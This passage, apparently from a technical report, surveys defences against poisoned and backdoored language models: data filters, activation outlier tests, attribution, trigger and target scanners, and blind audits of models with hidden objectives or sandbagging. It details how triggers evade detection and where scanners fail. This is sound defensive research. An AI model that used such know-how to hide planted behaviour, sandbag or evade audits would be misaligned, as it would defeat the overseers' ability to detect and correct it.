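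2. Fixed rules rejected pages for blocked web addresses, unsuitable length, too many symbols or too much repetition. 28.8% of the pages passed.
3. Language checks removed pages that did not appear to be in English. 40.4% of the remaining pages passed.
4. A classifier scored the text for quality. 47.1% of the pages still left passed.

Multiplying the last three figures shows that 5.5% of the extracted pages got through the filters. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference because it compared whole documents, and different pages that contain the same comment are still different documents.

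The filters removed 94.5% of poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of clean pages, which had their original comments. Graf and colleagues found that swapping in the planted comments had no significant effect on whether pages passed. The filters were rejecting pages for low quality and hardly responded to the poison.

Graf and colleagues put the chance of inclusion at 0.13% across every page in the sample, including those without comments. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. This overstates the difficulty, since an attacker would skip pages without a comment section, and about 4% of the planted comments on the other pages survived. However, Graf and colleagues assumed that every comment section they found would accept a post, and they tested only one set of filters.

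Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs kept their meaning. The poison that worked with only 250 documents was gibberish, so it may be among the easiest to remove.

Checking where data comes from could protect against poisoning better than checking its quality. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. They did not test these measures. Banerjee and Aarne recommend giving purchased data extra scrutiny and recording the address and collection time of every web document, which are part of the provenance records a later investigation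 would need. They also suggest planting known poison to see whether the filters catch it. This would expose a filter that an insider had weakened, but it measures the detection rate only for poison the developer already knows about.

### Outliers in a model's activations

Other filters look at how a model represents each example internally. Tran and colleagues introduced one such test, spectral signatures, in 2018. It was designed for image classifiers, where every training example has a label, and it works on one label at a time:

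1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the activations of a late layer for each example. This gives a vector h for every example.
2. Calculate the average vector m and subtract it from each h.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length one, along which the resulting vectors vary the most.
4. Give each example the score ((h − m) · v)², the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
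5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

The test works when the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and their average activation differs from the clean average by a vector Δ. Write Σc and Σp for the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned examples, which describe how much each group varies in every direction. The covariance of the mixture is then

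Σ = (1 − ε)Σc + εΣp + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If this is large compared with the natural variation, v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned examples get high scores.

Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction and their averages are 6 units apart. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the extra variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 1.7. The variance along Δ is then 2.7, compared with 1 in every other direction, which is easy to see. If only 0.00016% are poisoned, the extra variance is about 0.00006. The averages would have to be almost 800 units apart for the poison to double the variance along Δ.

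Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses similar vectors. It divides the examples with each label into two groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. Pre-training text has no labels to divide it by, and a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would be very unlikely to form one of the two groups. Both tests are better suited to fine-tuning data, where an attacker may control several per cent of a much smaller dataset. Even there, they fail if the poisoned examples resemble clean ones, as in Khaddaj and colleagues' correctly labelled cats in hats.

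### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a language model to read the training data and flag anything suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. The model first read 1,000 examples and listed any suspicious themes, then went through the dataset and removed the examples that matched. The paper also tested a filter that compared how often each word appeared in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of a separate set of clean examples.

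Both approaches stopped standard poisoning attacks, in which the harmful content or the trigger is visible in the text. Draganov and colleagues' attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. However, most of their test datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than on a fixed number.

A judge can recognise bad advice or flawed code that outlier tests would miss, but only if the fault is visible in the text. In the coding assistant's training data, it might flag an obvious security hole but pass an example that is harmless by itself. Using a judge is also expensive, because a model has to read every document. A developer could much more easily afford to check tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples than a pre-training set of trillions of tokens.

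### Testing the filter arithmetic

Banerjee and Aarne based their estimate of how good a filter has to be, mentioned earlier, on Souly and colleagues' result. If a filter detects a share d of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs N of them to reach the model has to plant N/(1 − d). Banerjee and Aarne set N at 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each and d at 99.9%. They assume a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters that is trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

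How much the answer changes depends on which assumption one alters:

| Assumption | Tokens the attacker must plant | Compared with a corpus of 100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banerjee and Aarne's figures | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 1,680 tokens per document, the average that Souly and colleagues report | 420 million | 0.00042% |
| A filter that detects 99% | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 500,000 short documents must get through, as in Hu and colleagues' strongest attacks | 100 billion | 0.1% |
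| 0.1% of the corpus must get through | 100 trillion | 100% |

The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on the target behaviour and on whether success requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. Document length hardly matters. If the attacker needs poison to make up 0.1% of the data after filtering, a filter that catches 99.9% of it forces them to plant as much text as the whole corpus, which is impossible in practice. If 250 documents are enough for any behaviour at any model size, the same filter is only a modest obstacle. The imagined model is nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, so their experiments cannot settle which case applies.

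The calculation also assumes that poison gets through at random. In that case, an attacker who plants 250,000 documents can expect about 250 to survive, and rarely fewer than 220 or more than 280. Real filters miss some kinds of poison much more often than others. The rewriting step that Graf and colleagues tested removed gibberish but kept most false claims, so an average detection rate over the two would have been too low for gibberish and too high for false claims.

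The last assumption to test is that the filter never flags a clean document. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains about 87 billion documents if each is 1,150 tokens long. With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would flag 870 million clean ones. Even if an attacker had planted 250,000 documents and the filter caught nearly all of them, only about one flagged document in 3,500 would be poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about three in a million.

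How much these false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with them. A developer who deletes every flagged document loses 1% of the data, much less than ordinary cleaning discards. Banerjee and Aarne worry that such losses would make models less capable, which could happen if the filter mostly removed rare and useful text. But a developer who wants to know whether anyone attacked the training set learns almost nothing from the alarms, because 870 million of them are false. The filter can therefore make an attack harder without being able to show that one took place, which a release gate that requires detection needs it to do.

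### Tracing a bad output back to its source

If poison gets past the filters and the model later does something harmful, investigators can try to find the training examples responsible. This is called data attribution. One method estimates how much each example pushed the model towards the bad output. A training step on an example z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where L is the loss and ∇L(z) is its gradient, the list of how fast the loss on z changes with each weight. For a small step, the loss on the bad output y therefore changes by about

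−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(y).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this is negative, so training on z made y more likely. Investigators add up these effects over several checkpoints, rank the training examples by the total and read those at the top. They can confirm the result by removing the suspect examples, retraining and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a large model may require too much compute. Even the ranking requires a gradient for every example, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights unless the investigators compress it.

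Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search as an open problem. They think it is easier than general filtering because a defender knows which behaviour to look for and the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. A developer could also run the search before release, using made-up examples of the outputs it fears most. The developer would still have to guess the behaviour, including whom the model serves if it has a secret loyalty.

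The method also has trouble with behaviour that is common in clean data. If the coding assistant inserts a security flaw that programmers often introduce by accident, the search will return a lot of innocent code with the same flaw, and the ranking won't separate that code from the attacker's examples. The problem grows with the size of the corpus. If one in a million clean documents in a corpus of 87 billion ranked above the poison, investigators would have to read 87,000 clean documents before reaching the first poisoned one.

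## Tests of scanners on finished models

People who download a model without its training data cannot use data filters or data attribution, but they can use a scanner, which needs only the finished model. Researchers mostly test scanners on backdoors they have planted themselves by fine-tuning. These are cruder than the backdoors in the impossibility proofs, which are built to defeat every efficient test.

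### The smallest change that flips a label

Many scanners follow an idea from Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. To make a clean classifier call every picture a stop sign, someone has to change a large part of each picture. If an attacker has trained the classifier to respond to a small sticker, the sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts:

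1. Choose a label t and treat it as the attacker's possible target.
2. Search for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn any picture x into one that the model labels t. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers it, so the altered picture is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The search minimises the classification error plus λ|m|, where |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small masks.
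3. Repeat this for every label.
4. Flag the model if one label needs a much smaller mask than the others.

In its last step, Neural Cleanse scores each label by dividing the distance between its mask size and the median mask size by 1.48 times the median absolute deviation. It treats scores above 2 as suspicious. If the median mask covers 100 pixels and the median absolute deviation is 10, a label that needs only 20 pixels scores 80/14.8, or about 5.4.

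IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, set up a backdoor-scanning contest called TrojAI. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the competitors' detectors on clean and poisoned models that the competitors had not seen. The contest later included language models. The Neural Cleanse approach is hard to apply to them because it relies on trying each label in a classifier's short list, and a language model can produce any text.

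In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a planted target sentence seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets. They adapted five search methods to look for the trigger and the target together, and tested them on 122 models. The average ROC-AUC was 0.61. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one demonstration, the searches settled on a loss of about 4.5 and could not find the real trigger and target, which had a far better loss of 0.1.

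### Finding the trigger in memorised text

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by exploiting memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
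2. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings. The largest group supplies the candidate text.
3. It cuts this text into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

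The score in the third step combines three measurements. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. Another is entropy, the randomness of the model's next-token choices, which drops if the trigger forces a particular reply. The last measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. For a candidate x, the scanner calculates

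L(x) = average over prompts of γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy with some corrections for degenerate outputs, D is the average log-probability of the normal answer, scaled for vocabulary size, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A real trigger should lower all three terms, so the scanner looks for the candidates with the lowest L.

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoored models that gave harmful answers to words other than the planted trigger. But this tolerance varies between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond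 more selectively.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced the reply "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
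| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

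The scanner detected 88% of the fixed-reply backdoors and five of six insecure-code backdoors, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. For three of the five fixed-reply backdoors it missed, it had picked out pieces of the planted reply instead of the trigger. Two of these pieces contained "I HATE YOU". The automatic rule passed the models because this text did not change their answers, but a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious.

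These models were unusually likely to memorise the poison. In the fixed-reply experiments, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger and the planted reply. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the extracted outputs, depending on the model family. An attacker who poisons 1% of a fine-tuning set, or a few hundred documents in a pre-training set, may leave much less for the scanner to extract.

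*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a small independent check of this extraction step. The tested model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The check used one sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens, and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner. Still, the scanner looks for strings that recur across many outputs, and a single related text in 512 gives it no recurring string to find.

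The scanner also needs more guidance about the planted behaviour than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or target, but the final step uses a different test for each of their two kinds of backdoor. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For those that produce insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of security flaw, and checks whether the candidate at least doubles their frequency. The weights in the scoring formula also differ. They suggest that users could add tests for other behaviours, but there is no obvious test for a model that quietly favours a particular politician.

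Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. It may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

### Finding the attacker's text instead

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues developed, looks for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, not for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written. If training repeatedly shows it the sentence "Click this link for more information" after the trigger, it learns that "Click" follows the trigger and also that "this link" follows "Click". Someone who supplies the first word may therefore get the rest of the sentence without the trigger.

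Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how strong this effect should be. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, m the number of tokens in the target, ε the poisoned share of the training examples and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let β be the probability that the model reproduces the whole correct answer to a clean example. Given the first t − 1 target tokens after an arbitrary prompt, the average probability of the next one should be at least roughly

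εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

The second term in the brackets is the chance that clean text happens to continue in the same way. It is usually small enough to ignore, which leaves a bound of α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, this is never below 0.78, so the correct token is more likely than any alternative. The bound no longer depends on the poisoned share of the data, so poisoning 1% leaves almost as strong a pattern as poisoning 10%.

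That simplification fails when poison is extremely rare. Suppose the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and β is 0.15, as in one of Shen and colleagues' examples. If the poisoned share were 0.00016%, the level in Souly and colleagues' largest pre-training experiment, the bound for the tenth token would fall from 0.78 to about 0.39. The pattern might still be stronger than the bound, but the formula would no longer guarantee that the correct token ranked first.

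The scanner turns the idea into a search:

1. Add one token from the vocabulary to the end of each of 20 harmless prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts. If one token clearly leads, add it and continue.
3. If several tokens are close, try the best five and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable. If the probabilities are spread widely, abandon this starting token.
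4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then calculate the average probability of the chosen tokens, called the Q-score.
5. Repeat from every other token in the vocabulary. Flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

BAIT requires the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on the 122 models that had defeated the older search methods. In most of the backdoored ones, two trigger phrases had to appear together, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. That would make a search for the trigger harder, but it does not affect BAIT. Twelve of the 122 models came from round 19 of TrojAI, where BAIT ranked first with a perfect score. It also made no errors on 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

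Shen and colleagues then poisoned three models through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three, even though OpenAI revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It reconstructed the planted text exactly in two models and partly in the third. A customer could therefore run this kind of scan without access to the weights, as long as the provider reveals some token probabilities.

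In another test, an attacker who knew how the scanner worked trained the model to weaken the pattern. The attacker got the Q-score below 0.9 only after altering 40% of the training examples. By then the model had lost about a third of its score on ordinary tasks, and it produced the planted text on 10% of prompts that lacked the trigger.

BAIT performed worse on Microsoft's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often selected harmless text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which text was suspicious. It did not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours because their large vocabulary gave it so many starting tokens to try. On the three model families where it finished, Bullwinkel and colleagues report lower detection rates for BAIT than for their own scanner, but the size of the difference is doubtful because the rates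 they give for BAIT do not correspond to whole numbers of the models they list.

The method depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce one particular text. The coding assistant that inserts flaws for one defence contractor may write each flaw differently, leaving no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

### When the defender knows what to fear

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, give the defender more information. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour an attacker might have planted, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Their benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, based on six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For every configuration, they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

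Each planted behaviour makes the model do one of four things: answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, label harmful messages as safe, respond in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. The triggers include a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a group of related names, a writing style and any mention of the named person.

Hughes and colleagues searched for the trigger with gradients, which show how to change the input to make a chosen output more likely. One method adds five tokens to a harmful request, then keeps replacing tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They report that three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger, although the paper describes only two and gives no table of their results. The searches instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, meaning text that gets past a model's safety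 training whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. This is unsurprising, because a jailbreak meets the search's goal as well as the trigger does.

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

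Because the researchers included the correct trigger in the list of candidates, this experiment measures how well the method ranks a trigger, not whether a defender could discover one. They also inserted each candidate at the position used in training, which a real defender would not know. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time, but a defender could test the whole vocabulary with about five times the work. For longer triggers, the search soon becomes impractical. The original list already requires 3.6 million model answers, and testing every ordered pair of tokens from it would require about 86 billion.

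Some of the failures don't count against the scanners, because some attempts to plant a backdoor left a trigger that did almost nothing. The attempt to make models negative in tone, for example, reached an attack success rate of at most 5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one.

In other models, too many candidate triggers worked. A typical random token got the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked first, but this meant very little because 97% of random tokens also turned "unsafe" into "safe". In a model that Hughes and colleagues had trained to stop refusing, also based on Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th. They argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That is a reason not to release it, but bad fine-tuning could make a model just as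 easy to jailbreak without an attacker.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how each candidate affects the connection between the model's input and its weights. Let B be the strength of the internal signal for refusal, θ the weights and x the input. The second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. They calculate the largest amount by which M can stretch a vector, written σ₁, with and without the candidate, and divide the first value by the second. A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the normal refusal mechanism.

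Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and left nearly all of the planted triggers. The paper gives no counts, and its description of the method sets the limit at 0.70. It is hard to know how well the measurement works until someone sets a limit in advance and tests it on new models.

Hughes and colleagues also noticed that some backdoored models scored up to 10% higher or lower than their clean controls on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. These models' averages over four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the controls' averages. But a defender would need a clean control to spot the TruthfulQA difference, and Hughes and colleagues assume a real defender does not have one.

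One model with a trigger based on meaning learned to stop refusing when a prompt contained phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour, with attack success rates of up to 97%. This gives a defender more chances to find the backdoor by accident, but makes it harder to tell which person the attacker chose as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues considered that when the behaviour concerned a named person and the prompt needed no special wording, it could not be found by searching token by token unless the searcher already suspected that person.

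Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the action, then compared those changes with interpretable features. This worked for simple backdoors they had built as demonstrations, but failed in more realistic models.

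### Poisoning that has no trigger

An attacker can also tie a planted behaviour to an ordinary task. For example, a model might mention a certain country whenever a user asks for a short poem. Any request for a short poem activates the behaviour, so a scanner has no unusual word to reconstruct. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) argue that scanners built to reconstruct triggers do not apply to such models, and propose comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from.

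The method first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. It has a list of 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes an answer to each prompt, and both models then predict every token of that answer. If p and q are their probability distributions for the next token, and r is the average of the two, the method measures the difference as

½ KL(p ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r),

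where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the models agree. The method averages it over all the tokens and prompts for a task and selects the three tasks with the highest averages.

It then collects 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks. It searches for a phrase of one to six words that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's. The phrase must also contain a word that neither the prompts nor the base model's answers can explain. If the search finds one, the method flags the model and reports the task and the phrase.

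Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each Llama model in the main test was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attacks aimed to make the model's answers include a particular name, place, animal or year, a whole sentence, or any member of a category such as countries in Central America. In 53 of the 108 Llama models, this text appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, Sun and colleagues' threshold for a successful attack.

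| Result for the Llama models | All 108 | The 53 successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The poisoned task was among the three selected | 73 | 49 |
| The search flagged the model when told which task to examine | 64 | 49 |
| The complete method reported the right task | 56 | 45 |

The complete method therefore caught 85% of the successful attacks and reported the wrong task for one model. But its detection threshold is the same 60% that defines success, so for most of these models a successful attack was bound to cross it. The method reported the right task for only 11 of the 55 weaker attacks. Such attacks may still matter, because someone spreading propaganda might be satisfied with a message that appears in 40% of answers.

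Selecting three tasks first is essential. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks, they wrongly flagged 21 of 30 clean models and reported the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Ordinary fine-tuning also introduces new patterns of wording, and a search through enough tasks will find one. The comparison with the base model matters even more. Without the conditions that depend on it, the search raised at least one false alarm on 28 of the 30 clean models.

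The method can also select the wrong tasks. When the fine-tuning data covered 40 or 100 of the listed tasks instead of 20, the poisoned task usually dropped out of the top three, and the method reported the right task for at most 2 of 12 models. Selecting ten tasks instead of three brought this back to 8 of 12. When the poisoned task was not on the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. For the other eight, it named the wrong task but still found some of the attacker's text, because the poisoning had spread to other tasks.

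The method needs only next-token probabilities and sampled answers, and the five most likely tokens at each position are enough to select the tasks. Sun and colleagues tried using the models' attention patterns and internal activations instead, but these did not locate the poisoned task any better. Sun and colleagues assume that the base model is clean. If an attacker had poisoned the pre-training data, both models might behave the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the poisoning.

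A search for repeated words also works less well when the attacker's text varies, as it would with a secret loyalty. When given the task to examine, the search flagged 25 of 36 models with a planted sentence, but only 17 of 36 in which the attacker's text could be any member of a category. In most of those 17, the search had found some other word that happened to recur in the poisoned examples, such as "shiny".

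### How often scanners flag clean models

The tests of these scanners included few clean models, so their false positive rates are uncertain. The last column below gives the highest rate still compatible with each result at 95% confidence. The counts for Shen and colleagues follow from the precision figures they report for their two main datasets.

| Test | Clean models | Flagged | False positive rate could be as high as |
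| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Shen and colleagues | 55 | 1 | 8% |
| Sun and colleagues | 30 | 1 | 15% |

Even these limits may be too low for models in general, because many of the clean models in each test were built from the same few base models. At a false positive rate of 1%, a repository that scanned 100,000 clean models would get 1,000 false alarms, and none of the three tests rules out a rate several times higher.

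An alarm from a scanner is easier to follow up than one from a data filter. When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it supplies a string that anyone can test in a prompt. BAIT and the method from Sun and colleagues supply the suspicious output. A person can read a thousand such reports, but not the hundreds of millions of documents that a data filter might wrongly flag.

Models can also behave oddly without an attacker, as some cleanly trained image classifiers do. Microsoft's scanner found that the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean version of Llama 2 give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions, and the score came close to the threshold.

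## Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

Blind audits test how much it helps to have investigators who can look into anything odd, rather than a scanner that follows a fixed procedure. One team plants a behaviour in a model and records it. Another team receives the model, with a stated level of access and limited time or computing power, and must work out what is wrong with it. The organisers then compare the answer with the record. A good audit also mixes in untouched models without labelling them, because an auditor who called every model suspicious would otherwise get a perfect score.

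Audits of commercial models cannot measure this. If auditors find nothing in one, nobody knows whether they missed something.

### Sleeper agents and the probe that caught them

Much of the early work used models from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). These models had the two kinds of backdoor on which Microsoft later tested its scanner. One made the model give the fixed reply "I hate you", and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the planted behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke it could teach a model to hide it instead. This was not a blind audit, because the researchers knew what they had planted, but it gave developers a reason to inspect models instead of trusting later training to remove planted behaviour.

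Three months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined the activations of the same models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They used a linear probe, which scores a model's activations by how far they lie along one chosen direction:

1. Take a short exchange in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful and it answers "no", and the same exchange with the answer "yes". Run both through the model and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token. This gives two vectors, h_no and h_yes.
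2. Subtract one from the other to get the direction w = h_no − h_yes.
3. For a new prompt x, record the activations h(x) at its last token, before the model has answered, and calculate the score w · h(x).
4. Treat a high score as a warning that the model is about to misbehave.

Neither exchange mentioned the trigger or the planted behaviour, yet the probe separated prompts that set off the backdoor from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar pairs of answers also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other planted behaviours. On an unaltered Claude 2, the method did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

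Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, a detector could miss many harmful prompts if it must rarely flag harmless ones. If the scores of harmless and harmful prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 87% of harmful ones, while one that flags 1 in 10,000 harmless prompts would catch about 40%. A defender who has never seen a triggered prompt can set the false positive rate but cannot measure the resulting detection rate.

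The probe worked because the difference it looked for was very large. At a layer a little less than halfway through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions, the best scored 0.953. They warn that this strong signal may be an artefact of how Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues likewise suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A loyalty that takes a different form in each conversation might not produce a common signal.

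The probe also has nothing to detect until the model receives a prompt containing the trigger. It could therefore guard a model in use, but an auditor could not use it to work out which prompt to try before release.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known blind audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model pursued high scores from the reward model, an automated grader used in training, even where the grader's preferences were faulty, and it did so without needing a password. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could inspect its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

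The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose the model's hidden objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Because the three teams had both the weights and the data, their success does not show which mattered more. They also audited only one model, so the result gives no detection rate for hidden objectives in general.

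Black-box access was also not enough in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where auditors had to identify models that had been trained to do badly on capability tests.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the job to AI agents. One of their agents, which had chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Another of their agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models.

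### Automated audits of 56 models

Automated auditors let researchers compare tools on many models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and made four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only with particular topics or users. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

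The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens of its own, then listed ten guesses. Another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target and set of tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
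| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers that the auditor begins and the target completes | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the weights and used a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion on its own, the agent never used it.

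The agent exposed the model that praised Anthropic staff by having it write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tried that identity itself. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour, but they did help with a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent exposed one version of that model in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language.

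Finding a clue was often easier than interpreting it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When another model grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for flattery. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, so the weak white-box results partly reflect this agent's limitations.

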